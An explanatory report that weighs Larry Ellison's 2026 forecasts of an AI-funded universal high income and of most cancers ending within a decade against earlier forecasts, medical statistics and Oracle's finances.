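# Larry Ellison's October 2026 predictions of an AI-funded universal high income and the end of most cancers

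## What Ellison said and what the terms mean

Larry Ellison is the co-founder, executive chairman and chief technology officer of Oracle, a US company that sells databases, business software and cloud computing. On 27 October 2026, at Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas, he made two forecasts that the press in several countries reported. The first was that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would make goods far cheaper, and that governments could tax the value the machines produce and use the money to pay everybody a high income. The second was that most cancers would disappear within five years, and certainly within ten.

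Ellison made both forecasts on the same stage, but they depend on largely different things. A universal income funded by a tax on machines depends on parliaments as well as engineers. Whether cancers disappear depends on tumour biology, new treatments, and how long doctors need to test those treatments in patients. Either forecast could come true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

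### The keynote

Ellison made his forecasts about income and cancer during a product presentation, and he has a commercial interest in people believing the medical one. Oracle's event page lists his talk as the last of three mainstage keynotes, under the title "The new Oracle Health application suite and the age of AI", and he spent much of it on that subject (Oracle, 2026). *Larry Ellison’s AI pitch to Epic hospitals* (Bruce, 2026), written for the hospital trade press, covered the talk as a sales pitch to hospitals that already use electronic health records from Epic, a rival company. Ellison wanted them to add Oracle's AI modules. *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic* (Smith, 2026) gives a longer account of the talk, including his discussion of voice commands for doctors, insurance approvals and a national-scale patient portal.

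The journalist Ayala Or-El, who covered the conference for the Israeli news site ynet, wrote the most detailed accounts of the forecasts, both in Hebrew. *רוב סוגי הסרטן ייעלמו בתוך 10 שנים* (2026), or "Most types of cancer will disappear within 10 years", came out on 30 October. *החזון של אורקל* (2026), or "Oracle's vision", followed on 3 November. In the second article, Or-El writes that Ellison's talk is traditionally a high point of the conference, partly because he rarely limits himself to products and likes to make bold statements that become headlines. Other senior people at Oracle were more careful that week and talked about the time and money that AI already saves their customers.

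Ellison, who is 82, spoke alone before Seema Verma joined him for a conversation. Verma runs Oracle's health and life sciences business and previously ran the US government agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Oracle built much of this business by buying Cerner, a maker of hospital record systems, in 2022. Verma asked the questions and was also the executive responsible for the products on show, which may be one reason the forecasts were so loose.

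Verma asked why health mattered so much to him. According to Or-El, Ellison answered that it was personal. His mother died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. His whole family had decided he would become a doctor, and he had read a good deal about medicine. He knew his mother was ill and in hospital, but he was in denial and did not grasp how serious her illness was. Her death came as an enormous shock, and he described it as one of the hardest experiences of his life. This explains why he cares about the subject and makes it harder to dismiss the forecast as marketing, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

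Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was a guest at the same event and sounded less carefree than Ellison. *오라클, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* (Kang, 2026), an article about the growing partnership between Oracle and OpenAI, reports that he spoke with Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, on the keynote stage on 27 October. Or-El sums up Altman's message as a warning that the road to the future Ellison described is full of dangers. The Japanese trade publication Cloud Watch, in *「Oracle AI World 2026」2日目* (2026), lists recent security problems among the things he commented on. Altman also sells AI and, like Ellison, has a strong business interest in its success, but the two men differed over how difficult that success would be to achieve.

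### The claims one by one

Ellison started with cost, using a house as his example. If labour makes up 80% of the cost of a house and robots do all of the building, the cost could fall by 80%. The seller would still make a profit, he added, but no longer one of four times the cost of the materials. By his figures, a house that costs $500,000 to build includes $400,000 of labour and $100,000 of materials, so its cost would fall to $100,000 if the robots cost nothing to buy or run.

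Ellison then turned to taxes. Governments today tax what people earn by working. If robots take over more and more of that work, he proposed, governments should instead tax the economic value the robots produce. He was recommending this policy, not predicting that governments would adopt it.

The tax would pay for a high income for the whole population. Ellison called this "universal high income", a phrase Or-El prints in English within the Hebrew text. Ellison gave no year for it. Or-El reports only that it will happen within our lifetimes, which could mean the 2090s for the youngest people in the hall.

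Ellison was much more definite about cancer. In Or-El's rendering, he said AI's greatest gift to the world will be that most types of cancer vanish within five years, and certainly within ten. Counting from the day of the talk, those deadlines are October 2031 and October 2036. He also promised that the benefits would reach the whole world, not just rich people in New York or California. That promise could fail even if the science succeeds, because patients in poor countries might not be able to get the cures.

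The accounts attribute to Ellison four main ideas about how AI would bring this about. One is drug discovery and development. Another is diagnosis, and Smith reports that Oracle has built a model from the chip company NVIDIA into its platform to look for cancerous lesions in CT scans of the lung.

He spoke at greater length about surgery, saying that a robot can identify a tumour at the level of single cells, so it may be able to remove only the cancerous ones and do very little harm to the healthy tissue around them. He said the robots' work would go from good to nearly perfect as they improve, and the price would fall. Constellation Research's *Oracle CTO Larry Ellison on AI use cases for healthcare* records him making much the same point about robots and cancer surgery earlier, from the same company's stage. Becker's Hospital Review's *Curing cancer, streamlining EHRs top Oracle Health's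 goals* quotes him in 2024 calling it a good time to pursue a cure, "with a reasonable chance of being successful".

Ellison's remaining idea concerns clinical trials, in which doctors test treatments on patients. He argued that the patients who take part are not varied enough because large research hospitals and big-city medical centres run most trials. Oracle's health system will be able to connect to hospitals that use competitors' software, so patients could join a trial from anywhere in the world. He mentioned a network of trials in Africa that Oracle is involved in. Of his four ideas, this one is the closest to Oracle's own business. It would help researchers find patients faster and learn whether a drug works in more kinds of people, but it would not by itself produce an effective drug.

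Or-El notes that the cancer forecast is far-reaching and is Ellison's own, not an agreed medical view. The later article is more sympathetic, and Or-El reminds doubters there that self-driving taxis and a chatbot that answers nearly any question would have sounded like science fiction two or three decades ago. That is true, but it is a weak argument for this forecast because it doesn't count the predictions that sounded absurd and never came true.

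### How far the wording can be trusted

Oracle put recordings of the keynotes online after the conference, but its event page has no transcript, and Oracle does not share the slides from mainstage talks. The printed versions of Ellison's remarks come from journalists, whose accounts sometimes differ.

Reports of Ellison's remarks can differ in substance, as two versions of his story about his child's broken leg show. In Smith's English version, neither an orthopaedic surgeon at Stanford nor the radiologist could get the X-rays to come up on the screen, and it took a systems specialist to do it. In Hatoni (2026), *לארי אליסון*, a report in Hebrew, the doctor could not interpret the X-ray and called for a radiologist, who was not available, so the family had to wait for the radiologist's assistant. Hatoni's version is an argument for AI in diagnosis, whereas Smith's is a complaint about bad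 software. Smith quotes Ellison directly on the remedy, which was to let doctors ask for the images in plain English, and that fits the software version better. Since even a simple anecdote can vary this much between reports, it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one phrase in the forecasts.

Reports of the cancer forecast give similar but not identical timing. Nagraj (2026), in *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*, wrote within hours of the talk that most cancers would be gone in "five to 10 years". Or-El reports that Ellison expects this within five years and claims to be certain of it within ten. A cancer that disappeared in the ninth year would therefore be on schedule in Nagraj's version but later than expected in Or-El's.

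It is harder to tell whether Ellison meant most types of cancer or most cases. Or-El and Hatoni both write of most *types* of cancer, while Nagraj writes of most cancers. Ellison may well have said "most cancers", and the Hebrew may just be the natural way to put it, so the difference in wording is weak evidence. But the question has to be settled before anyone can score the forecast. Doctors distinguish more than a hundred types, and a handful of them, such as cancers of the breast, lung, bowel and prostate, account for a large share of all patients. Medicine could in principle defeat most types and leave most patients no better off, or defeat five types and help half the patients. An online poll based on the talk, *Which of Larry Ellison's healthcare predictions will become routine within five years?*, dropped the word "most" and listed "Cancer will disappear" as one of the options.

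The headlines also leave out details about the income. In Nagraj's, AI brings in "universal income", without "high". *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich* (Hale, 2026) has "universal high income", and Or-El reports the same three words, so there is little doubt that Ellison used them. Hale's headline also includes a condition that Nagraj's omits, that governments "will need to change". This condition matters more than the missing "high", because AI alone would not give anyone an income. A legislature has to pass a tax, a tax office has to collect it, and an agency has to pay out the money.

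### Income and tax: the terms, and the gaps

A *universal basic income* is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a work requirement. Proposals usually set it high enough to cover food and housing but not much more. A *universal high income* also goes to everyone, but it is large enough for a comfortable life, and its proponents expect AI and robots to make that affordable. Elon Musk was already using the term in contrast to basic income in 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

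A universal income can be "high" because the payment is large or because prices are low. Suppose a government pays $1,000 a month, a rather meagre basic income in the United States today. If every price then fell by 80%, as in Ellison's house example, that $1,000 would buy what $5,000 buys now, which most people would call comfortable. His points about costs and income are connected because the cheaper things become, the less money the government has to raise. The size of the payment alone is therefore not enough to judge the proposal. Rent, food, medical care and robot-built houses would all have to get cheaper, and they might not do so together.

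Ellison gave no figure for the payment. In the accounts of the talk, he also doesn't name a country or explain whether children and foreign residents would receive the money, or whether it would replace existing pensions and benefits. The country matters because, if the companies that own the robots are mostly American, the United States can tax them and many other countries cannot. The income could then be universal within one country without reaching everybody on earth.

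A *machine-labour tax*, often called a robot tax, is a tax on the economic value that robots and AI produce, meant to replace taxes on human work. The *tax base* is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers; most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning buildings, machines, software and the companies that hold them.

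An imaginary warehouse company sells $10 million of services a year and buys $4 million of supplies from other firms. The remaining $6 million is the value it adds. It pays $3 million of that in wages, so labour's share is one half. The company then installs robots, and its wage bill drops to $1 million while sales and supplies stay the same. A tax on wages has now lost two thirds of its base, while the amount left for the owners has risen from $3 million to $5 million, part of which pays for the robots. The sound core of Ellison's proposal is that if machines replace workers on a large scale, a government that relies on taxing wages will need another source of revenue.

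But it is hard to determine how much of the $5 million the robots produced. It could be the $2 million the company saved on wages, or less after subtracting what the robots cost. One could also argue for a larger share, since the warehouse could no longer run without them. The building, the software and the managers contribute too, and the company's books don't show how much value each adds. A government would have to tax something it can measure, such as the number of robots, profits or sales, and each choice gives a different tax with different ways to avoid it.

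Ellison named no rate and did not explain how to measure the tax base. It is also unclear whether he meant only physical robots or software as well. Oracle, the company he founded, sells AI agents, which are programs that carry out business tasks on an employee's behalf. An agent that does an accounts clerk's work replaces human labour, as a bricklaying machine does. If such agents count, the tax would apply to Oracle's products.

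### Cancer: what "disappear" could mean

Statisticians track cancer with three main measures, which can move in different directions. *Incidence* is the number of new cases in a population in a year, and *mortality* is the number of deaths from the disease in the same period. *Five-year survival* is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, usually compared with the share among similar people who do not have the disease.

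On the strictest reading of Ellison's forecast, most cancers stop occurring. In a country with 100,000 new cases and 40,000 deaths a year, new cases would have to fall below 50,000, and probably far below. On a looser reading, people still get cancer at the same rate but doctors cure nearly all of them, so there are still 100,000 new cases but perhaps 5,000 deaths. On a third, still looser reading, patients live with cancer for decades under treatment, as many people now live with HIV. Deaths would fall then too, but more people would have cancer at any one time, and it would be odd to call this a disappearance. In the accounts of the keynote, Ellison does not choose between these readings.

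If Ellison's methods work as he hopes, they should mainly reduce deaths from cancer rather than the number of new cases, so it seems fairest to judge his prediction by mortality. Robotic surgery treats existing tumours, diagnosis finds them, and clinical trials, as he described them, are for people who are already patients. New drugs might prevent some cancers, and doctors can sometimes remove a growth before it turns malignant, but these methods mostly treat the disease rather than prevent it. More and better diagnosis can even raise incidence for a while, because doctors find tumours they would otherwise have missed.

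Five-year survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. A man whose cancer is diagnosed when it causes symptoms at 67, and who dies of it at 70, does not count as a five-year survivor. If a scan had found the tumour at 63 and treatment had done nothing for him, he would still have died at 70, but seven years after his diagnosis. He would then count as a survivor, and the five-year rate would improve. Statisticians call this lead-time bias, and an AI system that is very good at reading scans could produce a lot of it. A rise in five-year survival between now and 2031 would therefore not prove Ellison right unless deaths fell too.

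## Earlier forecasts of AI abundance and cancer cures

Nobody can check Ellison's cancer forecast before 2031, and his forecast of a universal high income has no date. But Ellison has made other predictions about AI and medicine, Elon Musk has been promising a universal high income since 2023, and Americans have been setting deadlines for defeating cancer since about 1970. These earlier forecasts can show how often confident, well-informed people were wrong, and why, but they don't prove a new forecast false, because the new forecaster may have a tool that the earlier ones lacked.

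### Ellison's own record

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build data centres in the United States. It would invest $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion over four years. According to Fox Business' *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection* (2025), Ellison said at the announcement that AI could read a simple blood test and identify the cancers that seriously threaten a person's health. A laboratory would then sequence the tumour's genes, and AI would help design an mRNA vaccine for that patient's cancer. The vaccine would carry genetic instructions for a piece of the tumour so that the immune system learns to attack it. Ellison said robots could make it "in about 48 hours".

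Ellison's 48 hours was the time needed to make one vaccine once the whole system existed, and he didn't say when it would exist. Moderna and Merck were already testing personalised mRNA vaccines in cancer patients, and Moderna needed roughly six weeks to make each one. Those trials have continued since, and Stargate has had little effect on their timetable. The data centres progressed faster, and by October 2025 part of the site in Abilene, Texas, was running on land that had been empty in June 2024.

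In his keynote at Oracle's conference that month, transcribed in *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), Ellison said that AI robots would be much better surgeons than the best doctors. He gave the example of Mohs surgery for skin cancer, in which the surgeon cuts away a thin layer, checks it under a microscope for cancer cells, and repeats this until the tissue is clean. He said a robot with microscopic vision could see the edge of the tumour while cutting, so it would not need to stop to check each layer.

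He also described a device that would sequence everything in a blood sample, including the fragments of DNA that tumours shed. He said the immune system clears many early cancers on its own, so a very sensitive test would frighten people who need no treatment, and doctors might treat them anyway. But he said AI could now tell the harmless cases from the dangerous ones. He gave no year for the robots or the blood test.

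Ellison's only medical promise with a date was about software. He said Oracle had already rewritten Cerner's programs for clinics and would have the version for acute hospitals, which treat serious short-term illness, "next year", meaning by the end of 2026. He presented a new health suite on stage in October 2026, but that doesn't show that hospitals are running on it.

Ellison is just as vague about timing outside medicine. In September 2024 he predicted constant AI surveillance that would keep citizens "on their best behavior", but *Billionaire Drools That "Citizens Will Be on Their Best Behavior"* (Landymore, 2024) reports only that he expected it soon. He has almost no record of dated forecasts about medicine, so readers cannot use his past predictions to judge how far to trust him on cancer.

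Ellison has become more certain. In 2024 he spoke of a reasonable chance of a cure, and by 2026 he was sure that most cancers would end within ten years. He had already discussed the four methods he relied on in 2026 (drug design, diagnosis, robotic surgery and better access to trials) in the 2025 talk, without attaching a deadline to them, so it is hard to tell what changed his mind.

His view of work also changed. In 2025 he rejected the idea that AI would replace all human beings and their endeavours, which Cabral, in *Oracle's Larry Ellison hails Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman as 'smartest engineers'*, took to mean that humans would remain the main drivers of society. He said AI would make people, including bricklayers, better at their jobs. A year later he predicted that robots would build whole houses. He already expected some of the abundance in 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI will create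 a better world, says Oracle’s Ellison* quotes him promising longer lives, better food and better houses, and he expected robot factories to make medical devices far cheaper. But he proposed no tax or universal income in that talk, and both would be less necessary if people like bricklayers kept their jobs.

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, used the phrase "universal high income" nearly three years before Ellison did. In London on 2 November 2023, he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that there would come a point "where no job is needed" and that people would get a universal high income instead of a basic one. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, point out that he did not explain the difference. They also recall that in 2018 he had called a universal income necessary if AI took over most jobs,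 so only the word "high" was new. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI and robotics were the path to "abundance for all", but Fortune (2026) found that he had still said little about what the income would look like.

Musk became more specific in a post on his platform X on 17 April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). He called for "checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He argued that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the cheques increased the supply of money.

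The argument that a universal high income need not cause inflation holds if output grows as fast as spending. If the cheques double what people spend and shops have twice as much to sell, prices can stay the same. If output rises by only half, prices rise by about a third. But a government could send cheques next month, while the robots may take a decade, and output does not grow evenly. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, objecting that everyone with a large cheque would compete for the same houses, land and schools. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser in India's finance ministry, replied that the scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long written in favour of basic income, grants in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic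 Income* that the prediction about inflation could come true, but calls it naive and wishful.

Musk repeated the idea in June, this time proposing that the Treasury send people money directly. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, notes that Musk named no funding mechanism or timeline. In July, The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reported his prediction that robots will make money meaningless within ten years. In the same interview, he said he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax", but that governments should simply issue the cheques. These positions are difficult to combine, because neither a high income nor a tax would have any use in 2036 if money had none.

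The investor Vinod Khosla, who also has a lot of money in AI, replied that Musk would be right "only if the politics permits this great abundance". According to *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Khosla thinks AI could in principle support a comfortable life for everyone, but that producing the wealth does not guarantee it will be shared.

On 29 September 2026, four weeks before Ellison's keynote, Musk told reporters outside the White House that the most likely result of AI was an age of abundance with a universal high income (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He also said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present had, including himself. When a reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk said that jobs have always changed. That doesn't answer the objection, because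 many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, and a treatment is of little use to someone who can't pay for it.

Ellison's version also covers wealth and medicine, but it is better in one respect, because it names a source for the money, the machine-labour tax. A tax moves spending power from the owners of the machines to everyone else, whereas payments not funded by a tax add to total spending. Ellison's plan therefore depends less than Musk's on output growing very fast, though the economy must still produce the goods people want. He is also more cautious about timing, saying "our lifetimes" rather than 2036. Other technology leaders have also proposed taxes on AI.

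Ellison's support adds hardly any evidence for Musk's forecast, because he adopted Musk's phrase and Musk is his friend and customer. In the 2025 keynote, Ellison praised Musk repeatedly and said Oracle had trained the first version of Grok, Musk's AI model.

### Amodei and Hassabis on disease

Two heads of AI companies with more scientific training than Ellison have made nearly as bold forecasts about disease. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trained as a biophysicist. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought cancer deaths and new cases could both be cut by 95% or more.

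Amodei's forecast also covers five to ten years, but it starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived at the end of 2027, his period would end between 2032 and 2037, about a year after Ellison's. If it arrived in 2035, his period would end between 2040 and 2045, about nine years after Ellison's.

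Amodei also lists limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress: cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, and laws and habits slow change. He expects cancer to be the hardest major disease to eliminate completely and would not be surprised if some rare, difficult tumours remained. He is less confident that the benefits will reach poor countries than that AI will produce them, whereas Ellison promised that they would reach the whole world.

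Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". As an example, he said AI could shorten the design of a drug, which is only the beginning of its development, from years to months or even weeks.

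In January 2025, Hassabis also hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, would have its first AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, he had moved the date to the end of 2026. Such delays are common in drug development, but curing all disease within a decade would allow for very few of them.

### Official deadlines for cancer

Governments have set goals for cancer for half a century, without AI. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. It gave the National Cancer Institute, the main US funder of cancer research, more money, more independence and new research centres. The law set no deadline, although people often remember it as a promise of a cure. In December 1969, during the campaign for the law, a citizens' committee told Nixon in a full-page newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer, and suggested 1976,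 the country's 200th birthday, as the date.

The campaigners compared the task to the moon landing, and the comparison misled them. Engineers in the 1960s understood the physics they needed to reach the moon, but biologists in 1971 had not found the human genes whose damage drives cancer, so nobody could have planned how to repair or block them. The campaigners missed their target date, but it would be unfair to call the law a failure, because the money paid for much of the research that later found those genes.

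In 2003 the director of the National Cancer Institute, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. Doctors would prevent some cancers, catch others early and turn the rest into illnesses that patients could live with. He had grounds for hope because scientists were just finishing the sequence of the human genome, and the drug imatinib had recently turned one form of leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one for most patients. But about 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, compared with about 557,000 in 2003. Deaths rose because the population had grown and aged. The death rate at a given age had fallen, but it was still far above zero.

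This is the closest precedent for Ellison's forecast. A cancer surgeon with the best available information made it, allowed twelve years where Ellison allows five to ten, and based it on a new technology that worked. Imatinib succeeded because a single genetic fault drives the leukaemia it treats in nearly every patient. Most common cancers have many faults, which differ between patients and between cells of the same tumour, so a drug that blocks one fault often leaves surviving cells that grow back.

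The goals since then have been more modest. In February 2022 President Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a programme begun in 2016, aiming to cut the cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, by at least half over 25 years. To meet that goal, the rate has to fall by about 2.7% a year until 2047. If "most cancers" in Ellison's forecast means only half of all cancer deaths, the rate would have to fall by 6.7% a year to halve in ten years, or by almost 13% a year to halve in five.

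### Watson for Oncology

None of those official goals involved AI, but IBM applied AI to cancer treatment with Watson, a computer system that beat two champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM then worked with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to build Watson for Oncology, which ranked possible treatments based on patient details entered by a doctor. IBM sold it to hospitals in India, South Korea, Thailand and elsewhere as a way to bring the expertise of a top American centre to patients who would never go there, much as Ellison now promises treatment beyond New York and California.

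In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by the program. In one test case, a man was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The documents also showed that its training data consisted mostly of invented patients, several hundred at most for each type of cancer, with treatments that a few doctors at the New York hospital preferred. The program therefore learned those doctors' habits rather than what happened to real patients after treatment, and the habits did not always suit countries with other drugs and guidelines.

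Some hospitals did find good agreement. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that the program's advice matched that of a panel of specialists for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients in Bengaluru. But agreement is a poor measure of success, because where specialists already make the decisions, a program can improve care only when it disagrees with them and is right. It might have done more good in a hospital without specialists, but a study of agreement doesn't measure whether patients there live longer.

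The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it. University auditors found that the system did not work with the hospital's new Epic records software. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

Watson's bad advice is weak evidence about the advice of today's models, which are much more capable. Its other problems had less to do with capability. Any AI that advises on cancer still needs records it can read and evidence from real patients. Watson could also choose only among existing treatments, so even perfect advice would not have cured patients whose cancers had no known cure.

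### Whether AI's progress makes this time different

Only two of these deadlines for beating cancer have passed, 1976 and 2015, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts before dividing. With no successes in two attempts, it gives the next deadline a one in four chance of being met. Nobody should take that figure seriously for Ellison's forecast, because the formula ignores everything we know about cancer.

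Earlier forecasts of cures failed because biologists did not understand cancer well enough, tumours varied and adapted, and it took years to show that treatments worked.

AI might remove the first of these obstacles, and its recent progress in mathematics is the best reason to think so. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude had found the proof under Alpöge's guidance. A day later, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Generations of failed attempts had been a poor guide to what mathematicians could do with a new kind of tool, so the failure of earlier forecasts is not enough reason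 to dismiss Ellison's.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because a model can try an idea, quickly find out whether a step holds, and try again thousands of times, all on a computer. Parts of cancer research are similar. AI can search the literature for neglected targets, propose molecules, analyse genetic data and write the software for a trial, and progress in mathematics should carry over well to those tasks.

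It carries over much less to finding out whether a drug helps people. No computer can yet check a cancer treatment as Lean checks a proof, so doctors have to give it to patients and wait. If a new drug needs four years in the laboratory and six in human trials, it would still take six years even if AI cut the laboratory work to nothing. On that schedule, a drug that entered trials on the day of Ellison's keynote would be ready in October 2032. That is too late for his five-year date and leaves four years before his later date for hospitals to adopt the drug and for deaths to fall.

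Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most new drugs help only a little, and it takes many patients and years to tell a small benefit from chance. If a drug saved nearly everyone who took it, the difference would show much sooner. So the ten-year forecast depends on AI finding treatments that are far better than today's, not just finding new ones faster, and doing so for many kinds of cancer within the next few years.

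For the universal income, the mathematical results are evidence that machines can take over highly skilled mental work, which makes a shrinking wage bill more plausible than it was in 2023. They have little bearing on whether robots can lay bricks cheaply on a muddy site, and none on whether a parliament will tax the robots' owners.

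## Oracle's accounts, contracts and health products

Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, a company worth roughly $400 billion, so a 10% rise in its share price makes him about $16 billion richer. If AI spreads as he expects, Oracle will gain mainly by renting out the computers that run it and, on a much smaller scale, by selling software to hospitals. His stake is a good reason to check his forecasts, but it doesn't refute them. People who believe in a technology tend to invest in it, and Ellison may have had Oracle invest heavily in data centres because he already expected AI to change the world.

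The day after his keynote, at the same conference, Oracle told investors that its free cash flow would reach $30 billion in the year to May 2029 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had expected Oracle's to still be negative that year. Oracle's shares rose as much as 14% on the day of the forecast, after losing about 60% since its previous investor meeting in October 2025 (Cailian Press, 2026, *甲骨文，大涨10%*).

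### How the computing business works

For most of its history Oracle sold database and business software, which costs little to copy once written. To rent out computing, by contrast, Oracle first borrows money and sells new shares. It then builds a data centre or, more often, leases one from a developer, and fills it with GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. It rents this computing to AI developers under contracts that last for years, but spends most of the money before it receives any rent.

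In Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Clay Magouyrk described three ways Oracle gets others to pay some of the initial cost. A supplier may let Oracle pay for equipment as the customer pays rent, a customer may buy the chips and have Oracle run them, or a customer may pay Oracle in advance. A customer who has already bought the chips is also less likely to abandon the contract. According to Oracle, the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by the end of May 2026.

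To make a profit, Oracle has to collect more in rent over the life of the chips than it spends on chips, buildings, electricity and interest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it will. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors' close reading of the 2026 annual report, points out that Oracle combines its old software business and its new computing business in one segment, so nobody can work out the profit on computing alone. The combined margin fell from 63% to 59% in the year to May 2026.

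Oracle also warns in that annual report that its data-centre leases often don't match its customers' contracts in length or price. In December 2025 the company disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud computing, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If a customer signs for five years and then leaves, Oracle may have to pay rent on the empty building for another ten years.

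Demand has been strong so far. Magouyrk told analysts in September that customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs, and that when contracts on older chips ran out, Oracle renewed them or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher. Most of those chips were at least four years old, which suggests that chips don't lose their value as quickly as many people fear. But he was describing a market in which demand exceeds supply. Oracle's rivals are building data centres too, and if they all finish at about the same time, old chips may be the first to go unused.

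### The latest accounts

Oracle's most recent results cover the three months to 31 August 2026, the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. The next results are due on 14 December 2026. The table compares the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, using figures Oracle (2026) published on 10 September. Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that Oracle has not yet earned.

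| | Quarter to 31 August 2026 | Quarter to 31 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $19.3 billion | $14.9 billion |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $7.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Capital spending | $28.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Remaining performance obligations | $664 billion | $455 billion |

Revenue from cloud infrastructure, the business of renting out computing power, more than doubled in a year. But Oracle spent more on buildings and equipment in those three months than it took in from all its customers. It expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the full year, up from $55.7 billion the year before and $21.2 billion the year before that.

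Oracle's operating cash flow included $11.4 billion that customers had paid so far ahead of delivery that accountants treat part of it as a loan. Without these prepayments, free cash flow would have been lower, at about −$16.8 billion. Oracle can spend the money, but it has yet to provide the computing that customers paid for.

Oracle owed $125.3 billion in bonds, loans and other borrowings at the end of August, up from $92.6 billion in May 2025. It paid $1.4 billion in interest during the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. According to capefearadvisors, the interest rate on Oracle's new forty-year debt rose from 6.10% in September 2025 to 6.85% five months later. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk. Many funds may not hold bonds rated as junk.

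That is why investors cared so much about the cash forecast. Oracle told them that its spending would peak in the two years to May 2028 and that it would raise no more than $20 billion through May 2030, half from shares and half from debt. The limit doesn't cover advance payments from customers or credit from suppliers, and Oracle plans to use both. Oracle had already sold $20 billion of new shares that summer.

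Oracle (2026) also kept its target of at least $225 billion in total revenue in the year to May 2030, more than three times its 2026 revenue of $67.4 billion. Most of that growth has to come from cloud infrastructure. Oracle (2025) showed analysts a plan in October 2025 for cloud infrastructure revenue to rise from $18 billion in the 2026 financial year to $34 billion in 2027 and $166 billion in 2030.

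Oracle met the first of those targets, with $18.1 billion. It is on course for the second: if cloud infrastructure revenue keeps growing by $1.6 billion a quarter, as it did this summer, the 2027 total will be about $39 billion. But the 2030 target is nine times Oracle's 2026 cloud infrastructure revenue, and reaching it depends on AI companies having far more money to spend than they have now.

### The OpenAI contract and the Stargate sites

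Nearly half of the $664 billion is supposed to come from OpenAI. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Neither company has published the contract. Oracle's filings don't mention OpenAI or the $300 billion figure, according to capefearadvisors, which searched them. In June 2025, however, Oracle disclosed an agreement worth more than $30 billion a year without naming the customer. The reported figure is plausible because the two companies have announced data centres together, but it is an estimate by outsiders.

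Oracle can truthfully state in its annual report that no customer provided 10% or more of its revenue in the past three years. Accounting rules require companies to apply that test to past revenue, but not to list the customers who owe them future revenue. Oracle's customer base therefore looks well diversified even though its contracted future revenue depends heavily on one customer.

At $300 billion over five years, OpenAI would owe Oracle $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. To cover that bill from $20 monthly subscriptions alone, it would need 250 million paying customers, before it spent anything on staff or research. It is far more likely to get the money by selling businesses AI that does work they now pay people to do. To pay Oracle in full, OpenAI therefore needs something close to Ellison's vision of machines doing much of the world's work.

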